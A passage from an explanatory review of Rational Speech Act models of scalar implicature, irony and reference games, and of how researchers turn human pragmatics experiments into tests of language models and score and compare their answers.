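E is the average over those states, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If u is false in any of them, the literal listener gives that state a probability of zero, so the logarithm is minus infinity and the speaker never says u.

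Suppose again that the exam has equal priors and α is 1, but the speaker has marked only half the papers. She can't say "all", so if she has found a pass she says "some", whatever the full results are. A listener who knows this learns nothing about the other papers, and his probability for "not all" stays at 1/2 instead of rising to 3/4. If he thinks it equally likely that she has marked all the papers or half of them, it rises to 0.6. The model therefore lets the listener make the competence assumption to any degree, whereas it is all-or-nothing in Grice's argument.

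Goodman and Stuhlmüller's model of the bets on Laura's letters belongs to this family. But according to *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, they ran a simpler version, in which the speaker picks one of the states she considers possible and describes it as if it were true. She may therefore say "all" without knowing that it is true, which Grice's maxim of Quality forbids. So the close fit to the bets doesn't specifically support the equation above.

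Modellers have added other motives similarly. For polite remarks, they can add a second term to the speaker's utility for how pleasant it is for the listener to believe what she says, with a weight for how much she values kindness relative to information. A listener can then infer the weight along with the facts. This suits remarks like "Some people hated your speech", but each added motive gives the modeller another quantity to adjust.

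### How good are the fits?

Most tests of the model have used reference games, in which a listener guesses which object a speaker means. In one example, the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker is allowed one word. "Blue" fits two objects, but a speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. So when α is 1, the model's listener, on hearing "blue", assigns a probability of 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the blue circle.

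In Frank and Goodman's original experiment, participants bet by dividing $100 among the possible objects, or among the words a speaker might use. The researchers estimated the priors by having people bet on what a speaker meant when they couldn't understand the speaker's word. Goodman and Frank report that the model's predictions correlated strongly with the average bets, and that other researchers replicated the result. In later games, messages cost money or the speaker had to use a slow on-screen keyboard, and listeners took this into account, as the model predicts. But participants did badly on puzzles that required further rounds of reasoning about each other, and in one later study only about 15 per cent showed signs of such reasoning.

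A strong correlation with people's choices is weaker evidence for RSA than it seems, because a model that doesn't reason about the speaker would also correlate well with them. In the game with three objects, "green" and "circle" each fit only one object, so a literal listener and the pragmatic one give identical answers. For "blue" and "square", the literal listener gives a probability of 0.5 and the pragmatic one 0.6. Les Sikos and colleagues compared the two models in three experiments in 2021, and found that RSA fitted listeners' answers well but no better than a literal listener that used only word meanings and the prior. This is the most damaging result for the claim that reference games support RSA. It doesn't affect the evidence from Laura's letters, where a literal listener's answers would not depend on how many she had opened.

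*Article for November*, a Cognition and Culture blog post about this line of work, raises a different concern. If a third of participants take "green" to mean one object and two thirds another, the group matches a model that assigns probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, even if no participant had those probabilities in mind. The concern is reasonable, since few of the Leuven students who judged "Some oaks are trees" answered at close to the group's average rate.

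Further data have not shown that the basic model is sufficient. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write models of how people play reference games and run online experiments to distinguish between the models. The agents began with 50,587 answers from five earlier papers. The best models from that stage, along with standard RSA listeners, were the starting models for nine new experiments. The researchers then ran a preregistered test with 1,108 people, in which the winning models from two of the three runs predicted people's choices better than the best starting model.

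The best model overall still has a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a pragmatic listener. But it also favours objects with many features, and when a word fits three or four objects, it favours those with the fewest or the most features over those in between. It has 17 parameters, compared with at most seven for the starting models. Five of its mechanisms were almost useless, including one for black-and-white objects, of which there were none, but removing many more soon made the predictions worse. So mutual reasoning may be part of how people play these games, but how noticeable an object is seems to matter too.

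### What the modeller puts in

The exam example worked because the speaker had only two things to say. Suppose she can also say "some but not all", at no extra cost. With equal priors and α at 1, she now says "some" one time in three when not everyone passed, because the longer phrase is clearer, and also one time in three when everyone passed. The listener therefore learns nothing from "some" about whether everyone passed, and the probability of "not all" falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

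Grice's argument has the same problem, and the equations don't solve it. A modeller can recover the inference by assigning a cost to the longer phrase. A cost of 1 raises the probability of "not all" to 0.63, and a cost of 2 raises it to 0.70. Some cost is reasonable because the phrase is longer, but nothing outside the model determines the amount. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* acknowledges that choosing the alternatives is an open problem with no agreed method.

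Modellers also have to set α, usually by finding the value that best fits the data they want to explain. Most published values lie between 0 and 20. In the easy exam example, the probability of "not all" rises from 0.18 to 0.51 across that range, so the same model could predict that most listeners will reject the inference or that half will accept it. Raising α can also have much the same effect as adding a round of reasoning, and modellers often can't tell the two apart from the data. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the model when modellers choose the alternatives freely and fit α to the same data. They can test the model more strictly by fixing α on one experiment and predicting another, as Degen and colleagues did, or by using a statistical comparison that penalises flexibility.

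*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that the RSA model includes a literal listener, though nothing in the way Grice's hearer makes sense of a disappointing remark requires one. The paper adds that the RSA speaker is naive, because she plans for an audience that understands only literal meaning. Goodman and Frank include the literal listener because, without him, speaker and listener would reason about each other forever and the ordinary meanings of words would never enter the calculation. This practical reason is a good one if the model is meant to predict interpretations, as most of its users intend, but it is not evidence that hearers imagine such a listener.

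### Language models as suppliers of alternatives

Language models can estimate what someone might have said in almost any context, so researchers can use them instead of choosing alternatives by hand. Jennifer Hu, Roger Levy, Judith Degen and Sebastian Schuster (2023) used them to test whether people draw a scalar inference more often when the context leads them to expect the stronger alternative. They compared the models' estimates with human inference rates, both for different uses of "some" and for different word pairs. In both cases, inference rates were higher when the stronger alternative was more expected. Across word pairs, though, the relationship was robust only when they measured expectation of the stronger meaning, in any wording, rather than of one particular word.

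This makes scalar diversity look less arbitrary, but it seems to conflict with van Tiel's finding that inference rates hardly depended on how many people thought of a stronger word. The two measures differ, however, because a language model's probabilities reflect what writers tend to say in similar contexts, while van Tiel's measure reflects which replacements people can list for a word. Both the probabilities and the inference rates may still depend on something else, such as how distinct the two meanings are.

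In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) give language models a larger role. Their framework, SAGE, which is not a version of RSA, divides a pragmatic task into steps. It uses a language model to propose and evaluate possible utterances or meanings, while ordinary program code determines how the results are used.

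One of their tests used sentences like "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die". People tend to hear this as an unusual killing, perhaps an indirect one, because "killed the sheriff" would have been simpler. For a typical and an unusual situation, a language model generates sentences a speaker would normally use. The program rules out a situation if any of its generated sentences is simpler than the actual one, then picks the likelier of those that remain. Across fifteen stories, it gave the expected answer about 80 per cent of the time for both the roundabout sentences and the plain ones. When asked directly, the same language model (GPT-3.5) nearly always chose the typical situation, so it was almost perfect on the plain sentences but almost always wrong on the roundabout ones.

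Tsvilodub and colleagues turned Grice's account into a procedure for interpreting answers. For example, Betsy is asked how Alex's performance went and replies "Alex sang a song" or "Danny's performance was excellent". A language model checks her answer against a list of maxims, a program selects the most plausible violation, and the language model suggests what Betsy might have meant. The researchers compared the results with the choices of 285 people on 120 such items, and with human data on twenty stories from an earlier study. On average, the three language models tested chose the intended meaning more often with this procedure than when asked a single direct question, and their answers were closer to the human ones. The improvement came from the two weaker models, and GPT-4o gained little.

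The controls make it doubtful that the maxims caused most of the improvement. When the researchers replaced them with irrelevant statements, such as that the answer "provides evidence that Paris is in France", or left them out, the procedure still did better than the direct question. The real maxims added only a small further improvement. In a separate check, GPT-3.5 judged nearly every maxim to have been violated, whereas people were much more reluctant to do so. Human raters found its suggested interpretations about as natural as the intended meanings the researchers had written. Tsvilodub and colleagues tentatively conclude that a good supply of possible meanings may be enough, without checking the maxims. That would count against Grice's account as a description of processing, but these results come from older language models and can't show what people do.

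### Irony and exaggeration

Basic RSA cannot interpret figurative language. The literal listener assigns zero probability to any state in which the sentence is false, so the speaker never uses the sentence for that state, and the final listener never considers it. If someone says "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, the model's listener must conclude that the speaker likes blizzards. Earlier extensions, by Justine Kao and others, dealt with this by letting the speaker convey a feeling instead of a fact. A person who says her coffee cost a million dollars is conveying annoyance, and the listener infers that the price was high but not a million.

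Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, leave the speaker's feelings out and add a rhetorical strategy r, such as irony or exaggeration. A function f_r replaces literal truth and specifies which meanings m an utterance can have under that strategy in context c:

L0(m | c, u, r) ∝ f_r(c, m, u) · P(m | c)

When a speaker is being ironic, "amazing" can mean "terrible". The pragmatic listener works out an interpretation for each strategy and averages them, weighted by how likely each strategy is. The table shows the average gap between the models' probabilities and people's, for remarks about the prices of kettles, laptops and watches and for remarks about pictures of the weather. Lower figures mean a closer match.

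| Model | Prices | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model with feelings, pragmatic listener | 0.044 | 0.128 |
| (RSA)², literal listener | 0.044 | 0.165 |
| (RSA)², pragmatic listener | 0.047 | 0.123 |

The "literal" listener here applies the rhetorical strategies but doesn't reason about why the speaker chose her words. It does slightly better than the pragmatic listener on prices, so reasoning about the speaker added nothing there, though it clearly helped for the weather. The weather fit also depends partly on human data, because the researchers trained a small neural network on people's answers to obtain f_r and used people's own estimates of how likely irony was.

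They then used language models to supply the probabilities for fifty short stories, half of them ironic. In one, a teacher says of a pupil who did badly in an entrance examination, "This one is really sharp." Another language model wrote fifty alternative remarks for each story. A literal listener with no strategies gave the right meaning an average probability of 0.73. When the program first chose the more likely strategy, the average rose to 0.85 for the literal listener and 0.84 for the pragmatic one. Only the ironic stories showed a gain. On the sincere ones, the literal listener's average fell from 0.95 to 0.77 because the language model too often classified remarks as ironic.

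To find out what the pragmatic listener contributed, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues replaced the language model's estimate of how likely each meaning was in each story with equal probabilities. The pragmatic listener's score dropped from 0.84 to 0.51. Most of its success had come from the language model's estimate, and very little from reasoning about what else the teacher could have said. The researchers attribute this to the alternatives. For the story about the pupil, the language model produced remarks such as "Her scores were well below average", which are mostly literal ways of saying the same thing. A speaker with many equally good ways to express the right meaning is unlikely to choose any one of them, so her actual remark is weaker evidence for that meaning. Replacing a hand-picked list with a generated one therefore doesn't remove the problem of alternatives, because the result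 still depends on which sentences are on the list and how many of them mean the same thing.

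## Turning a human experiment into a test for a language model

SAGE and (RSA)² use language models as parts of a theory of how people interpret remarks. Researchers also test the models themselves by giving them tasks from human experiments and comparing their answers with people's. They have to convert each task first, and small decisions about how to do so can change the result.

In *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines*, Tsvilodub and colleagues converted eight experiments that used Marty's game with three open boxes and a closed one. People in those experiments had drawn several inferences from "or" much more readily than the one from "possible" to "not certain". The conversion is a useful example because it stays close to the human procedure. The scores are out of date, since all sixteen models date from 2023 or earlier and OpenAI had withdrawn the one with the best overall fit by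 the time the researchers submitted their paper.

### Describing the boxes

The human participants saw pictures of the boxes and judged whether a statement about them by a child, Sam or Mia, was "good" or "bad". Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced each picture with sentences such as "Box 2 contains a yellow ball and a blue ball". The prompt (the text given to the model) also explained that the closed box has the same contents as one of the open ones, and gave examples of what Sam and Mia could work out from this.

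The human participants first practised on control sentences and learned after each answer whether they were right. The researchers copied these practice trials, with the correct answers, into every model prompt. Practice can change how people understand a task, as it did in Noveck's game with the parrot and the bear, and worked examples may affect a model's answers similarly. But these examples used only control sentences, whose answers don't depend on an implicature, so they didn't show how to judge the critical sentences.

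Each prompt then listed "good" and "bad" in random order, because a model that tends to pick the first option would otherwise appear to have a consistent interpretation. The prompt ended with the unfinished sentence "I would judge this utterance as", so that the model's next word would be its answer.

Putting pictures into words can change a task for people too. Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024), in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, gave 302 people a reference game in the same kind of text that a model would receive. They chose plainly wrong answers fairly often, whereas almost nobody had done so in an earlier game with pictures. In the RSA model fitted to the choices made with text, 12 to 14 per cent counted as random guesses. So when a model given text answers differently from people shown pictures, the format may be part of the reason.

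Researchers also have to decide whether to let people reread the text. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) gave 120 people short puzzles about who had kissed or avoided whom. People who could reread the statements got 85 per cent right, and people who couldn't got 73 per cent. GPT-4 got 81 per cent, so whether it did better than people depended on whether they could reread. The version with rereading is the fairer comparison, because a language model can draw on the whole prompt when it produces its answer, although Goldberg and her colleagues consider the version without rereading more natural.

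### Scoring the answer

Tsvilodub and colleagues did not let the models write replies. They looked up the probability that each model gave to "good" and to "bad" as the end of the prompt's last sentence. An answer option o may consist of several tokens, t₁ to tₙ, so they used the average log probability per token:

score(o) = (1/n) · [log P(t₁ | prompt) + log P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

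The option with the higher score counted as the model's answer. This made the test a forced choice, because it ignored everything else the model might have written.

Averaging compensates for length, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so long answers tend to score lower. It can also reverse the result. In an invented example, the options are "good" and "not good". A model gives "good" a probability of 0.20 as the next word and "not" a probability of 0.25, and after "not" it gives "good" a probability of 0.60.

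| Way of scoring | "Good" | "Not good" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability | 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 | Good |
| Average log probability per token | −1.61 | (−1.39 − 0.51) ÷ 2 = −0.95 | Not good |

One-word options such as "good" and "bad" largely avoid this problem. But a forced choice also hides how close the two probabilities were, since 0.20 against 0.19 counts the same as 0.90 against 0.01. The model may also have given much of the probability to words that aren't on the list, such as "fine". *Hey, wait a minute* (2025) raises a related objection to tests of dialogue, where the researcher has to choose one wording as the correct response even though many others would be acceptable.

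### Failed controls

The researchers who tested people kept only participants who got at least 70 per cent of the control sentences right in the experiments that compared several inferences, and at least 80 per cent in the others. Tsvilodub and colleagues instead ranked the models by their accuracy on the controls and kept the best five.

| Experiments | Bar for people | People's average | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-70b | Mixtral-Instruct | Mixtral | Mistral-Instruct |
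|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several inferences compared | 70% | 89% | 94% | 69% | 74% | 65% | 54% |
| Ignorance inferences | 80% | 95% | 72% | 90% | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| "Or" with "every" or "must" | 80% | 94% | 76% | 86% | 71% | 82% | 75% |

None of the five models would have met the human standard in all three sets of experiments. GPT-3.5 would have passed only in the first row and Llama-2-70b only in the other two. In one set, two of the models scored barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it is hard to learn anything from their answers to the critical sentences there. A fixed standard would have left few models to compare, but it would have treated models and people alike.

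### Comparing the rates

For each condition, Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated the share of sentences for which "good" scored higher than "bad", and compared it with the share of human answers that were "good". Like people, Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-Instruct gave answers that fitted the inferences from "or" but not the scalar implicature. Four of the five models also accepted "a yellow ball or a blue ball" more often when blue was possible than when it was impossible, as people had, while the fifth, Mistral-Instruct, always accepted it.

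The researchers measured overall fit by using a straight line to predict the human rates from each model's rates. R² is the share of the variation in the human rates that the line accounts for. It was 0.68 for GPT-3.5, 0.66 for Llama-2-70b, 0.42 for Mixtral-Instruct, 0.23 for Mistral-Instruct and 0.18 for Mixtral. The margins of error were wide (0.60 to 0.92 for GPT-3.5), so the order of the top two means little. The overall R² also doesn't show how much the fit varied between cases. Llama-2-70b had an R² of zero for free choice inferences and at least 0.90 for each of the other six cases.

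R² is a generous measure here. The comparison included the control sentences, so a model got credit for telling plainly true sentences from plainly false ones. R² also measures how well a straight line fits the rates, so it can be high even when the model's rates differ from people's. If people accepted three kinds of sentence 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time and a model accepted them 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, R² would be a perfect 1.

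The acceptance rate also depends on how researchers combine results across items. Suppose a condition has ten items and, when its probabilities are rescaled over the two options, a model gives "good" a probability of 0.6 on six items and 0.1 on the other four. Counting the items on which "good" is more probable gives an acceptance rate of 60 per cent. Averaging the probabilities gives 40 per cent. Averaging each option's log probabilities, converting both averages back to probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one gives 35 per cent.

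Franke and colleagues tried all three methods on GPT-3.5's answers to the reference game. Counting the winners was the only method that matched people's choices both as speakers and as listeners. The other two overestimated how often listeners would choose the object that Gricean reasoning predicts. However, the winning method had two adjustable numbers for each condition, and the researchers acknowledge that these would in principle let it fit almost any result in which the expected answer was the most common and the plainly wrong answer the least common. No method accurately predicted people's answers to single items. GPT-3.5's scores varied a good deal from one item to the next, but not in the way people's answers did.

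### Other ways to get an answer

A researcher can also let a model write a reply and code it by hand, as Clark did with the merchants' replies. This avoids fixing the reply's wording in advance, but the results then depend partly on the coder's judgement. Goldberg and colleagues recoded the models' free replies from an earlier study of the kissing puzzles and found that the original coders had scored 25 per cent of them ungenerously or wrongly. The coders had marked one reply as an error although it gave the expected answer, "No". It also included a confused explanation, which may have been the reason.

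*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of reading a model's answer on a single test covering irony, metaphor, indirect requests and four other topics.

| Readout | How it selects an answer |
|---|---|
| Free text | The model writes a reply and a person codes it |
| Full wording | The option whose own words are most probable |
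| Label | The option whose letter or number is most probable, after the prompt has listed them all |
| Rating | The option to which the model gives the highest rating on a five-point scale |
| Similarity | The option whose numerical representation in the model is closest to that of the story |

Labels were the best readout for three of the four models, and free text was slightly better for the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. For one older model, the best readout varied by topic. The choice of readout seemed to matter more for weaker models. A researcher who tried all five readouts and published only the most favourable result would mislead readers even if every number was accurate, so the paper suggests registering the analysis in advance.

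Some findings hold when the way of scoring a model's answers changes. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models favored popular options both when it scored single letters and when it scored full answers.

### Asking for a judgement or measuring probabilities

The hidden-box test used the probabilities of answers to a question about a sentence. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) call this metalinguistic prompting. They argue that it tests both what a model has learned about language and whether it can report this when asked.

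To test whether a model predicts that "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" and not "is", researchers can directly measure the probabilities of the two words immediately after the phrase. They can also use a prompt that quotes the phrase and asks which word is likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways. Hu and Levy ran four experiments on six models, with tasks that ranged from predicting a word to choosing the better of two sentences. The direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as the prompts, and the results of the two methods agreed less as the task moved further from word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

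They compare this to the linguist's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what she does on a particular occasion. Roni Katzir had argued that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because more time would not help it correct a mistake. Hu and Levy can fairly reply that giving a model worked examples, or having it write out its reasoning before answering, often corrects its mistakes without changing the model. However, their method requires probabilities that companies can withhold. OpenAI removed access to many of them for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

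The argument works best for grammar, where the correct sentence should usually be more probable than the incorrect one. It is less clear which sentence should be more probable if a model has learned an implicature. A speaker who says "Some students passed" already conveys "not all", so they have little reason to add it.

Cho tried both methods on sixty word pairs, with a hundred sentences for each. The direct measurement compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". For the prompts, Cho used three wordings, asking either which of these sentences one could conclude or about each separately. Results from the two methods correlated only weakly, typically at about 0.10 to 0.25, and sometimes not at all. Cho concludes that neither method consistently did better, although the prompts favoured the enriched reading more often in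 nearly all conditions. The models were three versions of Flan-T5, and Qwen2 with at most 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). They were small and are now old, so these figures may not apply to current models.

Both methods also have faults that could weaken the correlation. "The movie is not excellent" has an extra word, which lowers its total probability, and it sounds odd straight after "The movie is good". When the prompts offered both sentences, the enriched one was always number 1, so a model that favoured "1" regardless of content would have scored 100 per cent. Hu and Levy had used both orders and averaged the results. Neither method included an option for the literal reading, on which "good" leaves open whether the movie is excellent. Cho's results show that the choice of method matters, but not which method better reveals what a model has learned about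 implicature.

### A preference for "yes"

People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, reported a bias towards "yes" in language models, along with unstable answers. This bias could make the same model appear literal in one experiment and pragmatic in another. "Yes" counts as the literal reading when the question is whether "Some elephants are mammals" is true, but as the enriched reading when the question is whether "some" allows one to conclude "not all".

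Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), measured the bias with questions such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?", half of which had "yes" as the right answer:

bias = (number of "yes" answers − number of "no" answers) / number of questions

Bhatt and Ivanova tested sixteen models from four families and found no general preference for "yes". Models from the same family were biased in the same direction on a given set of questions, but a different set or prompt could reverse that direction. Adding two worked examples reduced the bias in three of the four families. Shifting the scores so that "yes" and "no" had the same average nearly eliminated it and usually improved accuracy slightly. This correction assumes that half the right answers are "yes". In a test of implicature, researchers would have to estimate the shift from the control sentences,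 because nobody knows in advance how often a model should accept the critical ones.

The wording of a question can also bias the answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) advises against testing for this bias with phrases such as "wouldn't you agree", because it is not always clear whether a "yes" means agreement.

Signal detection theory, from which Bott and colleagues took the measure d′ for their timing experiments, also gives a measure of the preference for one answer. Let H be the share of true control sentences that a model calls "good", and F the share of false ones. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Then

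- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means a preference for "good", and a positive one a preference for "bad". The table shows two invented models.

| | True controls called "good" | False controls called "good" | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Model B | 60% | 10% | 75% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

An accuracy threshold does not distinguish these models. But Model A will probably accept more underinformative sentences than Model B, even if they handle implicatures in the same way.

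Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, points out that a preference for one answer cannot push sensitivity below zero, so that preference alone cannot explain a model calling false sentences "good" more often than true ones. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, does not isolate the preference, since *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that it altered both sensitivity and criterion.

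Another check is to remove the critical sentence from the prompt. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B chose the expected answer to every item with "some" and "all" even without the remark that was supposed to convey it. Their perfect scores are therefore not evidence that they inferred anything from the word "some".

### What else the task demands

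A model taking the hidden-box test has to apply the rule about the closed box before its interpretation of "or" matters. Developmental psychologists call such extra requirements task demands, and worry that a child may fail because of them rather than because the child lacks the ability under study. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether the same happens with language models. They gave thirteen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters the same problems in more and less demanding forms. For example, the more demanding form required a model to write the next numbers in a pattern, while the less demanding form only required it to give the right numbers a higher probability than the wrong ones.

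The less demanding form generally produced better results. The gap tended to be larger for smaller models, and it was also larger early in a single model's training. However, one family of models showed little change with size, and one of the four kinds of problem gave no reliable effect. Still, the overall pattern means that a small model's failure on a complicated task is weak evidence about its pragmatics. Hu and Frank distinguish making a test less demanding from making it easier. Removing a confusing story from an arithmetic test makes it a better test of arithmetic, whereas using smaller numbers makes it easier. Reasoning models can also work through a rule in writing before they answer, and researchers can vary how much the models write.

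Instructions affect models' answers, as they do people's. Goldberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the grammar of seven odd sentences, and its ratings were close to those of ordinary people. When the prompt asked for the ratings that professional linguists would give, five of the seven matched the textbook answers. A prompt that sounds like a logic exercise could presumably also lead a model to interpret "some" more literally.

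### One participant or many

Researchers disagree about how many participants a language model counts as. *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) treats each prompt as a separate person and lists 2,278 "GPT-4 Czech participants". *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compares 115 people with 240 separate runs of each model.

*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) shows why repeated runs of a model shouldn't be counted as separate participants. The study added "even" or "only" to sentences such as "Mike can bake a cake" and asked how able the person was on a scale from 1 to 5. The 108 human participants rated the sentences with "only" 4.31 on average. Llama 3.3 70B answered each prompt twenty times and rated every one of these sentences 5 every time. Raising the temperature barely changed its answers.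 Twenty runs of a model like this contain hardly more information than one, but a statistical test that counts them as twenty people will make the model's average look very precise.

Using several models helps only partly. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a word-listing task. No single model reproduced the full range of human answers, and neither did the models combined.

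In the hidden-box test, each model was in effect one participant who judged every sentence. A model that accepted 44 per cent of them must have varied its answers with the colours, the names or the order of the options. In one of the original experiments, people accepted 44 per cent of the sentences, largely because some participants usually accepted them and others usually rejected them. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) points out that two samples can have similar averages although their members answer quite differently. It is safer to treat each model as a single case, with the sentences as the sample, and to report how its answers vary across the sentences.

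### When the enriched reading counts as correct

Engineers usually test language models on problems with one right answer, and some tests of implicature likewise mark the enriched reading as correct. People would do badly on such a test. The table compares the human rates for two of van Tiel's word pairs, in bland sentences, with the rates for two invented models.

| | "Some", so not all | "Intelligent", so not brilliant | Score if enriched is correct | Average gap from people |
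|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 8% | 52% | – |
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 48 points |
| Model B | 90% | 15% | 52.5% | 6.5 points |

Model A has a perfect score but is far less like people than Model B. Something similar happened in Cho's study, which counted the enriched reading as correct for all sixty pairs. When the prompts offered two sentences to choose from, some of the Qwen2 models scored close to 100 per cent. In eight of the nine combinations of model size and wording, their results hardly varied from one word pair to another, so they showed almost no scalar diversity.

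Franke and colleagues argue that comparisons with people should use the full distribution of human answers as the standard. Marking the literal reading as correct would be no better, since most people infer "not all" from "some" in this task. A single right answer is a reasonable standard for control sentences and for ironic remarks that nearly everyone understands the same way. For scalar words, the standard has to be how often people draw each inference when given the same instructions and answer options as the model.

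## How language models' inferences compare with people's

Researchers have compared language models' inferences with people's since 2020. But most have counted only one interpretation as correct, and few have compared the full range of answers that models and people give.

### The early tests

In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) allowed for both the enriched and the literal reading. They tested a version of BERT, an early language model, trained on a large collection of sentence pairs to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. "Not all students passed" follows from "Some students passed" on the enriched reading, but on the literal reading it neither follows from it nor contradicts it. BERT's answers to pairs with "some" and "all" fitted the enriched reading 55 per cent of the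 time and the literal reading 36 per cent.

Three specialists had checked 200 pairs from a part of the same collection held out for testing. They agreed on hardly any implicatures, and on none from "some" to "not all". Jeretič and colleagues therefore thought that BERT had probably learned the inference from ordinary text. They called their results strong evidence that BERT had learned the implicature, but the evidence was weaker than that, because BERT's answers varied with the order of the sentences and with negation. BERT also treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms, and did the same with "or" and "and", so it lacked the literal meanings on which implicatures from those words depend.

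The same dataset tested presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes that Jo has a cat. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) later tested RoBERTa, DeBERTa, LLaMA and Gemma on presuppositions in conditional sentences. The models' answers broadly agreed with people's, but an analysis of what the answers depended on suggested that the models relied on shallow pattern matching.

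*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models understand indirect answers. Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and he replies, "I have to work." A model passed if it gave "which means no" a higher probability than "which means yes". On 600 such exchanges, twenty people averaged 86 per cent. Models trained only to predict text mostly scored below 60 per cent without examples in the prompt, not far above guessing. Models with further training on a wide variety of individually written instructions did much better. GPT-4 scored 82 per cent, and 86.5 per cent when the prompt contained five examples with the reasoning written out.

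Ruis and colleagues concluded that this kind of instruction training was important for pragmatic understanding. However, adding one example to the prompt raised a Cohere model's score from 60 to 73 per cent, and examples with random answers worked just as well. Evidently, some of the model's failures came from not having seen the format rather than from misunderstanding what replies like Juan's convey. *PUB* (2024), a larger set of tests, found that the advantage of instruction training shrank as models grew.

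The third early study, *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022), recorded which wrong answers models chose. In one story, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane says, "The latte is unbelievable here." The options included the right answer (Jane doesn't want to discuss it), the literal one (she thinks the latte is excellent) and others that only reused words from the story. The best models did well on most of the seven topics. When they were wrong, they usually chose the literal answer, as the 374 human participants did. Models did worst on humour, irony and remarks like Jane's that flout a maxim. Hu and colleagues suspected that the models had difficulty with social expectations.

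Removing the story hurt both people and models most on irony, which suggests that both relied on context where it mattered. But the models still did reasonably well on most topics when the story's words were shuffled, so they could often find the answer from its vocabulary alone.

The best newer models have largely overcome these difficulties. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave nearly all of Hu's items to eight models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 100 per cent on humour, 97 per cent on irony and 98 per cent on flouted maxims. On the indirect answers that Ruis and colleagues had used, it scored 86 per cent, equal to the human average in that study. Both sets of items had been public for years, so some may have been in its training data. The other seven models scored only 63 to 75 per cent on the indirect answers, although all had received instruction training, so such training is not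 enough by itself.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes models' pragmatic scores as well below human performance overall, based on the *PUB* results from 2024. That was a fair summary of models at the time.

### Telephone calls, news and invented dialogue

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, covers a wider range of material. Its 271 items are the 46 telephone remarks with "some", 31 passages from the *Wall Street Journal*, 144 invented exchanges and 50 stretches of natural telephone conversation. In one invented exchange, Bo offers to help and Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks", implying that Bo could buy them. The inferences in natural conversation can be looser. One speaker says, "We're close to the golf course", which is supposed to convey that the family plays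 golf near home.

The researchers gave each model a conversation and a proposed interpretation, and asked whether the interpretation was true or false. The recognition score is the share of items for which the model favoured "true". As a control, the researchers also asked about the interpretation without any of the conversation. Each cell of the table gives the score with the conversation, then without it.

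| | "Some" | News | Invented dialogue | Natural dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (with only) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.46 / 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4, with thinking | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 0.92 |
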